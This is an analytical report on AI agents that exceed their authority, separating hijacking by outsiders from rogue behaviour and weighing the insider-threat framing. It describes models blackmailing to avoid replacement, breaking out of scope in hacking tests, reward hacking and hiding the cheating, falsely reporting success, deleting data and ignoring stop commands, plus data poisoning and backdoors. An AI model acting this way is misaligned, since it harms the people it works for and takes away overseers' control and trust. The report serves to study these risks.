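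All of this comes from Anthropic's own investigation, which identifies the targets only by type. The company can see how people use Claude but not what the same group may have done with other models.

### Taking the outsider away

A counterfactual test helps when an outsider was involved in an incident but may not have caused it. The test is whether the same agent, with the same task, tools and permissions, would still have gone outside its authority without the outsider. If not, the case probably belongs with external attacks. If it would have, and no principal directed it, its behaviour was rogue.

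NIST uses almost this test to describe its third category of risk. Its announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, refers to models that may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

Removing the outsider gives the expected result in the clear cases. Without the hostile email, nothing prompts Copilot to send the employee's data anywhere. Without the title on the problem report, Cline's agent keeps sorting reports. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests involved no outsider to remove. This test can't identify an employee who misuses an agent, because removing the outsider leaves the employee in place, so an investigator has to rule out a directing principal separately.

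Sometimes an investigator can run the test. Suppose an agent sent out a confidential file after reading a suspicious email. The investigator can restore the agent to the moment before it opened the email, replace the email with an ordinary one and let the agent continue. Models do not produce the same output every time, so this takes many repetitions. If the agent sends the file in 40 of 50 runs with the suspicious email and in none of 50 without it, the email was the cause. If it sends the file in 40 runs either way, the email did not cause the leak. Anthropic replayed the PyPI incident in much the same way, though there was no attacker's input to remove.

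The test has a weakness even in simple cases, because it identifies causes, and an outsider can cause an act without directing it. Suppose an attacker knocks a company's database offline. A coding agent that needs the database finds a colleague's password in the project and uses it to reach a backup. The agent would never have needed the password without the attack, but the attacker only wanted to shut down the database and didn't know the agent existed. The incident involves both an external attack and rogue behaviour, and the company has to deal with both. The test should therefore take away only the outsider's attempt to steer the agent, not everything the outsider did.

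#### A harmless document

Suppose an agent is installing software on a company server and finds an old guide on the manufacturer's website that says to switch off the firewall during installation. The advice was reasonable for a hobbyist at home, but the agent follows it on the server, where it has no authority to touch the firewall.

The agent's behaviour was rogue, because it switched off the firewall without any attempt by the manufacturer to steer it. The test is to take away any such attempt and see whether the behaviour changes. Here there was none to take away, so the guide is still there and the agent still switches off the firewall. A crude version of the test would take away the guide itself and treat the manufacturer as an attacker, because without the guide the firewall stays on.

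This answer makes the classification depend on the intent of whoever wrote the guide. If a criminal had written the same guide in the hope that some agent would read it, the agent would have been hijacked, even though its conduct and the weakness an engineer has to repair would be identical. In Hardy's story, a customer came to know the name of the billing file, but Hardy gives no motive, so it is impossible to tell whether Tymshare suffered an attack or an accident.

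The test does not show where persuasion ends and attack begins. A shop's website might openly ask visiting AI assistants to sign their users up for its newsletter. Under the test, an assistant that does so without authority has been hijacked, because the shop meant to influence it and it would not have signed up its user without the request. But people see requests like this every day and call them advertising.

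#### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data. The model might then behave normally until a certain phrase triggers it to leak data. A company could deploy an agent built on that model a year later, even if the attacker had never heard of the company.

Although nobody is steering the agent when it leaks the data, it would not have learned to do so without the planted examples, so this is an external attack with a long delay. Like NIST, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) separates harmful content hidden in a model's training data or weights (the numbers the model learned) from misalignment with no such hidden content. If the model had picked up the same habit from web pages that nobody had planted, its behaviour would be rogue.

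Running the test properly would require training the model again without the planted examples. A company that rents a model from a developer cannot do that, and it usually cannot inspect the training data either.

Even a perfect experiment might give only a probability that an attacker caused a particular failure. Suppose a filing agent deletes the wrong folder once in 1,000 runs, and three times in 1,000 runs after an attacker has poisoned its training data. If the poison only ever adds deletions, it causes two of every three deletions after the attack. The company could then say that the attacker had a two-thirds chance of having caused any one of them, but not whether that deletion would have happened anyway.

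#### An agent persuaded by another agent

Suppose a company has a planning agent and a purchasing agent, and nobody may spend more than £10,000 without a manager's approval. The planning agent is late with a project, so it tells the purchasing agent to split a £16,000 order into two £8,000 orders, and the purchasing agent does so. No outsider is involved, so both agents are rogue. The planning agent's instruction doesn't excuse the purchasing agent, because the planning agent has no authority to waive the limit.

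If an outsider had first hijacked the planning agent, the answer would change for both agents, because neither would have split the order without the outsider. Chu warns that a single compromised agent can spread an attacker's purpose through a group whose members trust each other. The message may also be a fake that the planning agent never sent, a risk that Sotiropoulos and colleagues list separately.

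The test gives no clear answer if the persuading agent belongs to another company. Suppose a supplier's sales agent talks the purchasing agent into splitting the order, though nobody at the supplier told it to. The purchasing agent would otherwise have kept to the limit. To the buyer, this looks like a hijacking, since something outside the organisation steered its agent into misusing its access. But nobody at either company wanted this, and from the supplier's side the sales agent was rogue. Whether the purchasing agent was hijacked depends on whether another company's agent can count as an outsider when no human is behind it. The usual definitions of an attack don't settle this because they are based on human attackers. The question has practical relevance because of the messages agents sent one another during the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

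OWASP's category includes hijacked agents, but an organisation that wants to know whether someone attacked it has to trace the behaviour back to its start. Brömme argues that it may need to show what outside content the agent read, what instructions that content contained, which policy checks the organisation applied and what the agent did next. The agent's own account is not enough, because that agent may be the one under investigation. A company that kept only the final purchase orders would find two payments of £8,000, both under the limit, and no trace of the message that led to them.

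## How far a rogue agent resembles a human insider

A rogue AI agent can do damage by misusing valid access, with no outsider involved. Employees have always been able to do the same. Security staff call this an insider threat, and some researchers now want to extend the term to AI agents.

### What counts as an insider threat

The 2012 US *National Insider Threat Policy*, which covers federal agencies that handle classified information, defines an insider as "any person with authorized access" to a government resource, such as a building, a network or a file. The threat is that this person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm US security. A guide from ODNI, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, uses nearly the same wording for organisations in general, but refers to harm to the organisation instead of the country.

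*Defining Insider Threats*, from CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, also counts as insiders people who used to have access and people who merely know the organisation well. It distinguishes unintentional threats, caused by negligence or accident, from intentional ones, in which someone acts for personal gain or over a grievance such as a missed promotion.

None of these definitions requires malice, so several of the agents described above have close human counterparts. CISA's examples of negligence include an employee who ignores messages to install security patches, and the uptime agent that disabled security updates left its system exposed in the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form too early because it expected another confirmation page. This is much like CISA's example of an accident, someone mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document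 to a competitor.

Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to classify. It continued to attack a company after noting in its reasoning that the company was real, so its conduct was worse than an accident. But CISA's intentional insider wants money or revenge, and nothing suggests that the model acted for either reason. The nearest human equivalent may be an employee who breaks into a rival's files to finish a report for his manager on time. CISA's types don't clearly include someone who does deliberate harm because he is too eager to do his job.

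All three definitions also say "person", so read literally they exclude every AI agent.

### The case for covering agents

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) urge the US government to close that gap. They argue that an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can damage national security, whether or not the damage is intentional. AI models in government now meet both conditions, they argue, so programmes against insider risk should cover them.

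As evidence of access, Pistillo and colleagues report that the US Department of War has AI models on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil platform has over 1.3 million users. Staff can also build agents on the platform and run them on the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The agents are the strongest evidence, because an agent that holds a credential has access in the sense used in the definitions. A model that only answers typed questions cannot open a file by itself, even on a classified network, and many of the 1.3 million users may be using only a chatbot.

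On damage, the memo lists actions models have taken in experiments, including blackmail, sabotage, secretly passing information to outsiders and trying to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues add that such behaviour in controlled adversarial tests "does not necessarily entail" the same behaviour in deployment. Their claim is mainly about what models can do, which is a low standard, since almost any employee can leak a document.

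The definition includes unwitting harm, so ordinary mistakes are enough to support the argument without the blackmail. Agents make such mistakes outside the laboratory too. For example, the coding agent that deleted a production database on Replit would meet the definition.

This makes the second condition easy to meet, perhaps too easy. A faulty payroll program also has authorised access and can do unwitting harm, but insider programmes don't cover it. Unlike the payroll program, an agent chooses its own steps, so an administrator cannot list beforehand everything it might do with its access. Pistillo and colleagues mention autonomy in their summary but leave it out of the two core elements of insider risk. Their argument would be stronger if they added autonomy as a third condition.

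### The blackmail experiment

The best-known evidence that a model might act like a malicious insider is an Anthropic experiment from June 2025. The developer Simon Willison quotes an earlier version from the technical document that accompanied the Claude 4 models. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with a new system and was having an extramarital affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

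Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* extended the work to 16 models from several developers. Leading models blackmailed someone in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced both a threat and a conflict over goals, according to VentureBeat. In other scenarios, models leaked defence blueprints and, in the most extreme cases, took actions that could have killed someone. xAI's Grok 3 Beta wrote in its reasoning that using an executive's affair as leverage was risky and unethical, but chose to do so because there was little time.

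These rates apply to models that Anthropic deliberately left with no ethical way to achieve their goals. When an ethical option was available, the models preferred it. When the researchers removed both the threats and the conflicts over goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with a single exception. If one office task in 100,000 put an agent in the situation Anthropic tested, a 96% rate would mean roughly one blackmail attempt per 100,000 tasks. The experiment did not measure how often such situations occur.

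The researchers, quoted in Fortune (2025), called the consistency across models from different developers a sign of a fundamental risk in agents built on language models. The consistency is some evidence that the behaviour was not peculiar to Claude, but some of it may come from testing the models in the same kind of contrived scenario.

Anthropic compared the behaviour to that of a trusted colleague who suddenly begins to work against the company. The scenario resembles a known insider risk, since CISA names termination among the grievances that drive people to harm an employer. Companies usually cut off an employee's access before or during the dismissal meeting. A company can shut down an agent without any such meeting, and without putting the plan in an inbox that the agent reads.

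In June 2025, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The break-ins during its tests a year later were real, but they don't fit the pattern, because the models were trying to finish an exercise and nobody had threatened to replace them. The simulation in which Claude overrode a fictional chief executive comes closer. Developers have since replaced the leading models of mid-2025, so the blackmail rates are now mostly of historical interest.

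### Whether insider programmes would help

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI models may pose a greater risk than people, because agencies already run programmes for people. They are right that the official guidance has a gap. CISA revised its main guide on insider threats on 9 September 2026, about three months after their memo, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new material on AI covers only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive.

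In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, the security chief of SailPoint, counts AI agents among a company's insiders. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust warns that agents with broad, lasting permissions may act beyond their intended scope without any human intending it. Both companies sell tools for managing identities and access, so they would gain if customers agreed. But the warning is sound, as the Australian Signals Directorate's calendar bot and purchasing agent show.

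Agents may still be monitored despite the gap in insider guidance. The 2012 policy requires agencies to monitor user activity on classified networks, and an agent working under a user's account would presumably leave records there too. Existing programmes would be less useful for agents than for people, because much of what they collect is about people's lives. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) tells agencies to bring together the offices that know about employees' "background, conduct, and activities", including human resources and law enforcement. The records in the U.S. Government policy include polygraph results, foreign travel, financial disclosures and payroll files, most of which an agent would not have.

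The memo's recommendations draw more on AI safety research than on personnel security. Pistillo and colleagues propose adversarial tests in the setting where the agent will work, continuous monitoring, and further controls in case an agent gets past both. Testing models for this kind of behaviour is Apollo's own line of work. The memo also recommends one practice that carries over well from staff vetting. Agencies would define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, much as they judge people against common guidelines before letting them see secrets. An agency would then have a standard to apply after an incident, when it might otherwise be tempted to excuse a useful agent.

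### How agents differ from people with the same access

In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues call the potential insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by humans. They go further in their conclusion, writing that the models themselves "have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel".

The first version is fair if it refers only to damage, because a leaked file is just as public whether an analyst or an agent leaked it. But an organisation also has to prevent leaks, notice them and deal with whoever was responsible, and agents differ greatly from human insiders in those respects.

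One stated purpose of the federal programmes is deterrence. Under the U.S. Government policy, employees with clearances sign an agreement acknowledging that the government may use records of their network activity against them in a criminal case. An agent has no salary, career or liberty to lose. A warning in its prompt may still change its behaviour, but through a different and less durable mechanism. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect within three turns.

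Agents also give fewer early warning signs than human insiders. An employee who plans to steal may have debts or a quarrel with a manager, and colleagues may notice. An agent has no personal life to observe, and it may have been running for only ten minutes.

The short life of agents also makes access control harder, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Organisations built their identity systems for people with stable roles and fairly predictable habits. A payroll clerk who opens engineering drawings stands out because she has spent three years opening payroll files. An agent that started this morning has no such history, and its next task may legitimately involve the drawings.

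One traditional defence against insiders is to require two people to approve a sensitive act, such as a large payment. It works because the second person has different knowledge and probably makes different mistakes. Gekker and colleagues warn that two agents trained on similar data may share blind spots and fall for the same trick, so approval by a second agent is a weaker check than approval by a second person. It adds very little if both agents are copies of one model.

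Other differences favour the defender. If the company has kept the records, an investigator can pause a suspect agent, copy it many times and run each copy through almost exactly the same events with one email changed. An employer cannot do this with a suspect accountant. The company can also withdraw an agent's access at once, without a disciplinary hearing. Federal programmes must protect employees' privacy and must not retaliate against whistleblowers, which slows inquiries for good reason. An inquiry into an agent raises fewer of these concerns, although the agent's logs may contain private messages from the people it worked for.

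An agent's forgetfulness also helps the defender. An engineer who resigns still knows which server has the weak password, whereas an agent normally retains nothing from one run to the next unless the organisation stores its notes or someone trains a model on the data. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that defence data has already been used for training, so this advantage isn't guaranteed.

An investigator can read an agent's written reasoning, which nobody can do with a person's thoughts, but that reasoning does not always show what the agent believed. Anthropic had to retract a claim about its models' beliefs after relying on what they had written. A company that rents its model also depends on the developer to examine the model's internal workings.

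A critic could accept all these differences and still object that the comparison with insiders makes agents sound too tame. On this view an agent combines the hard parts of both threats. Like an insider, it starts with valid credentials and a legitimate reason to be on the network. Like a skilled outsider, it may know how to find flaws in software, and it can keep trying all night. Few disgruntled accountants could publish a malicious package and use it to get into a security company's database, as Claude Mythos 5 did. Gekker and colleagues take a related danger seriously enough to rank it among their ten most cost-effective priorities: they want researchers to model how an AI system might attack the infrastructure that hosts it. (Gekker works for Irregular, whose test environment Anthropic was using when its models broke into real companies.)

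The objection is persuasive for agents with strong hacking skills and a command line, but much less so for an agent that can only sort tickets. It also leaves out the advantages that an outside hacker has over an agent. A foreign hacker works from a machine that the victim cannot reach, whereas the organisation or its supplier controls the computer the agent runs on and can switch it off. They have this control only while the agent stays on that computer and somebody is watching it.

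### Can tests find a bad agent before deployment?

Agencies vet people before granting them a clearance, and the obvious equivalent for an agent is a test before deployment. In a survey that separates poisoned models from models that go wrong without an attacker, Chu argues that no such test can detect an "agentic insider threat".

The conclusion that tests cannot detect an agentic insider threat follows largely from the definition. Chu defines such a threat as an agent that passes safety evaluations before deployment, performs correctly under test conditions and has a misalignment that appears only in new circumstances, with no outside adversary involved. An agent that fails a test is therefore excluded by definition. This doesn't establish how many agents have such hidden misalignments or whether better tests would find them.

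The definition also blurs the claim that an agent passed the tests its developer happened to run with the claim that it could pass any test anyone could devise. The first situation is common and often curable. For example, the filing agent that deletes the wrong folder once in 1,000 runs has about an 82% chance of getting through 200 test runs without an error, because the test is too small to reliably reveal the fault. With 5,000 test runs, the chance falls below 1%.

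As separate evidence for the stronger claim, Chu cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, which found that standard safety training does not remove a hidden trigger once a model has learned one. An unlimited number of phrases or situations could serve as a trigger, so a tester cannot try them all. But the researchers planted the triggers on purpose. Their experiments show that such a fault can survive safety training, but not how often ordinary training produces one. If an attacker had planted the trigger, the case would also count as poisoned training data, even though Chu's definition does not require an adversary.

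Chu also describes drift, in which an agent with a long-term memory gradually changes as it accumulates experience. A test before deployment can imitate only some of the experience the agent will later have. The survey cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, a figure that Chu treats as a rough order of magnitude. A developer could put an agent through that many interactions before release, but would find it harder to predict what real users will ask of it.

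In many of the known cases from 2026, agents already misbehaved during testing, before deployment. Anthropic's models broke into companies during tests, partly because they had concluded that their targets were simulated. Such cases show that tests catch some dangerous behaviour, at least when someone reads the results. Anthropic found its first three incidents only when it went back through its old test runs. The cases cannot show that hidden misalignment is rare, since an agent that hid it successfully would not appear among them.

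## Why approved agents leave their instructions

Most of the agents that exceeded their authority in the tests of 2026 were trying to finish an assigned task. They left their instructions for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A developer can easily add a missing sentence to a prompt, but removing a habit that a model picked up in training is much harder.

### Limits that nobody stated

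When instructions are incomplete, an agent may fill the gap in a way nobody would have agreed to. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", presumably after stories in which a genie grants a wish literally and harms the person who made it.

The hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026 had such a gap. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models tested, the task prompt named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. The agents also had a live internet connection for downloading tools, but nobody told them what else they were allowed to do with it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

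The 19 unsanctioned actions came from only 10 of the 122 runs: nine of Mythos 5's 43 and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Most were part of a single line of activity by one agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. A missing sentence about the internet hardly explains why that agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged its malicious code.

A later AISI test gives better evidence of how much clear limits help. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in a simulation that touched no live systems, with the model's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then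 rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target, so a lack of stated limits cannot be the only cause.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The same instruction would give an employee some freedom, but only within the job. The reply was still poor, because a model that asks whether it may attack something needs a yes or a no.

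AISI considers the main limitation of this test to be that Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation. A model that concludes it is in a game might be bolder than usual, and one that concludes it is being watched by examiners might be more careful, so the test could overstate or understate how often Astra oversteps. The 29.2% also comes from a hacking exercise without the usual filters, so it doesn't measure how often Astra would overstep in routine work such as sorting invoices.

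### Instructions lost from working memory

An agent can also start with a clear instruction and lose it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. On her real inbox, the agent began trashing and archiving hundreds of emails without showing her a plan.

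According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses an overlong prompt. Suppose a model can take in 100,000 words and has already read 95,000 words of email. The instruction to wait for approval is perhaps ten words long, so a summary can cover the emails well and still omit it. The model's next prompt then contains the goal of clearing the inbox but not the instruction to wait, and deleting emails is an obvious next step.

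Yue's limit on the agent's authority still applied after the words were no longer in the prompt, so the deletions were rogue behaviour under the working definition. But at least at first, the model was breaking an instruction it could no longer read.

Yue then told the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., but it kept issuing commands, according to a description of her screenshots on Willison's site. She reportedly had to terminate it on its host computer (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026). Compaction doesn't obviously explain why the agent continued. Her messages may have reached the model only after it had finished a batch of commands, or the model may have received them and carried on.

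Another user offered a rival explanation for the deletions, suggesting that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had removed all such instructions she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue's case is more relevant to most organisations than the laboratory tests because it involved ordinary use, with no hacking task or disabled filters. However, it is a single case and rests mostly on Yue's own account. The weeks of success on the small inbox were a poor guide because that inbox was apparently too small to cause the problem.

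### How training rewards going out of bounds

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader, often another program, scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Developers repeat this over a very large number of tasks.

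The grader can reward only what it checks. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming task. Ten solve it properly, two copy the answer from a folder the model was not supposed to open, and 88 fail. The grader compares the final output with the correct answer, so it gives one point to each of the twelve successes and nothing to the rest. In a simplified version of the method, the training software subtracts the group's average score, 0.12, from each score. It then pushes the model away from the steps in each failure with a strength of 0.12 and towards the steps in each success with a strength of 0.88, whether the model solved the task or copied the answer.

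Now suppose a missing file makes the task impossible to do properly. Only the two attempts that copy the answer score a point, and the average falls to 0.02. Each of them gets a push of 0.98, while each honest failure gets a small push the other way, so everything the model learns from this task favours copying. If no attempt had copied the answer, every score would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing, so training can strengthen the habit only after some attempt happens to copy.

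OpenAI reported real examples of this in its August 2026 analysis of the models behind the July intrusion into Hugging Face. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. Instead, it found a flaw that gave it access to the library, copied the code and received a positive reward.

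In another training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social-media site and set its update time to a particular value. The site's interface had no way to do this. The agent explored the machine and found that its browser had far more power than the task needed. It then gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and was also rewarded for doing so.

OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of attempts in past training and test runs. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, and probing of the surrounding infrastructure increased during one of them. Most of the cheating was fairly mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in the saved history of a project.

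The reward explanation predicts a rising rate, but the rate could also rise just because the model gets better at finding flaws as training goes on. A stronger test would be to repeat the model's training with the shortcuts removed and see whether the increase disappears.

The models also sometimes tried to hide their cheating by erasing or altering their outputs. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers rather than the automated graders. This also fits the explanation, since the graders awarded the points. It also suggests that penalising the cheating a grader catches may not be enough, because the cheating it misses would still earn a reward.

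Developers cannot simply forbid shortcuts, because some are useful. An agent that removes a duplicate step from a nightly report, for example, has taken a shortcut. OpenAI notes that people often want an intelligent agent to find hidden efficiencies, which makes it hard to teach the agent during training which shortcuts are acceptable.

### Persistence on tasks that cannot be done

OpenAI set some impossible tasks by accident. In May 2026 an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on files stored online, but its environment blocked internet access. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get online by breaking into an internal store of software packages, one of the few tools it could reach. The attempt failed. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but with training on this scale it cannot easily ensure that every problem has a permitted solution.

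The same difficulty arose in ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion. Its creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. In OpenAI's own results, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Agents in separate runs had been leaving one another messages in the package store, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the unsolved 198. If that figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

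This is strong evidence that difficulty matters, although tasks that were never solved were not necessarily impossible. It is less clear why difficulty matters. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join the board as they were allowed more reasoning. Hard tasks take longer, and a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to find the board, so some of the apparent effect of difficulty may come from the extra time. OpenAI also lists the messages themselves among the things that drew agents away from their tasks. Some of the reasoning budgets were far larger than any in OpenAI's public products, so ordinary customers would rarely reproduce these conditions.

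METR, an independent evaluator, saw a similar pattern in models from other developers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. The article also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor. A false report of success need not involve unauthorised access, but it comes from the same pressure to produce a result.

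Agents went out of bounds even in some runs where the permitted route was available, so impossible tasks explain only part of the behaviour. AISI thinks mistakes in some of its prompts contributed by leading agents to believe that they could not succeed within the intended scope.

Better models will find fewer tasks impossible, but they will also get past more barriers. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). With safeguards off, AISI was testing whether the models could reach a goal, not whether they would respect a limit. But a mistake in the network's configuration let a model take an unplanned shortcut past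 part of the intended route.

### Side goals that appear during training

The causes so far all involve an agent pursuing its assigned task. An Alibaba-affiliated team encountered a stranger case while training ROME, a model for programming agents. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a firewall flagged traffic from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal networks and signs of cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

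The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with its training records, the alerts matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself. In one instance, it opened a remote-access connection from one of the team's cloud servers to an outside address. It also diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. None of the task prompts included instructions to do either, and the tasks did not require it.

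The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. An instrumental goal is one that helps with another goal, as earning money helps someone who wants to travel. But it is hard to see how mining cryptocurrency would help an agent finish a programming exercise, and the team says the tasks did not need it. The agent may instead have been imitating code from its training data. The developers drew on about one million public code repositories, and some public code mines cryptocurrency. The logs are good evidence that the agent mined cryptocurrency, but much weaker evidence of why. ROME was also still in training, so the episode cannot show how often a finished product would do the same.

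OpenAI has a clearer account of how its agents developed a habit of unauthorised communication. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, but in rare cases during training, agents also communicated when that tool was switched off. An agent would leave a note in shared storage, often as a reminder to itself. Another agent would find the note, infer that it was not alone and begin to exchange information. OpenAI believes that the models were generalising from tasks in which cooperation had helped, and that training then reinforced the habit. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

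Extra computing power can be an instrumental goal, which an agent exceeds its authority to get only because it needs the resource to finish its task. METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a task that required it to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude noted in its reasoning that the scorer checked only the output, so it searched online for a free AI model and used that instead to finish the task.

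METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. However, METR also says that, outside artificial scenarios, it knows of no agent that took egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents it studied overreached mainly to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them.

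### What ordinary instructions and safeguards change

The models in the Hugging Face incident ran without the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. Afterwards, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model would compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, and compared the light, generic instructions it uses for research models with the fuller instructions and harness of its products. In preliminary experiments, the product set-up could cut the rate more than 100-fold.

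If this result holds up, much of the behaviour depends on what surrounds the model, which a company can change without retraining the model. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together, so the comparison does not show which change reduced the behaviour. How often the behaviour remains after a 100-fold cut also depends on the starting rate. From 50%, the cut would leave one run in 200, which is still a lot for a company that starts thousands of runs a day. Customers who build their own harness and write their own instructions may not get the same protection.

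Training may also help. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports OpenAI's results on a test of whether a model goes beyond its scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in 0.0%.

This result seems to conflict with AISI's, in which Astra behaved much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two tests used different situations. OpenAI based its test on an incident it had just spent weeks investigating, and Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of misconduct without learning to respect limits in general. Astra may also have recognised one of the simulations and behaved differently in it. AISI says that past incidents are useful for testing new models but cannot reveal failures that no earlier model has shown.

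### How often agents overstep

AISI's most systematic count comes from a study of cheating it published in July 2026, before it discovered the unsanctioned actions in its own tests. AISI explains that the tasks were capture-the-flag exercises with a defined scope and rules, and that cheating meant taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit it. However, these rates are for hacking tasks, which mostly involve looking for ways around barriers.

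METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes more everyday work, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 public cases happened in real use. It scored each case for overreach and deception with the help of an AI grader, and 25 cases involved both. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

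A list like this shows that such behaviour occurs outside tests, but it cannot show how often, because nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for the 44 cases. METR chose the most interesting examples from its own evaluations, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models. That may have more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how badly Claude behaves. METR also cannot rule out worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

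OpenAI came closest to measuring how agents behave in ordinary work when it simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. It reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were realistic and numerous, an advantage over a single hacking exercise. But OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and it acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can show.

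Progress has not been steady. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also did not accurately disclose what it had done.

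GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. It could also continue without asking the user, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it is difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope with letting it push through obstacles. Customers want an agent to retry a failed download but stop when an administrator has deliberately blocked it. The agent may receive much the same error message in both cases.

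## Damage done with valid permissions

Like the uptime agent that disabled security updates, an agent with a key to a company's live database can do serious damage without getting past any block. Several of the best-known losses of 2025 and 2026 happened this way, during everyday work, when nobody had asked the agent to hack anything and there was no sign of an attacker.

### The Replit database

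In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs code from a user's plain-language description. Lemkin had called a "code and action freeze", during which nothing on the live system was supposed to change. Tom's Hardware reported that on the ninth day of his experiment he discovered the agent had deleted the live database. The database had held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to figures Fortune (2025) took from Lemkin's posts.

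The agent could write to the live database while it was still building the app. The deletion went through, so the freeze was evidently just an instruction to the agent, and no lock on the database enforced it.

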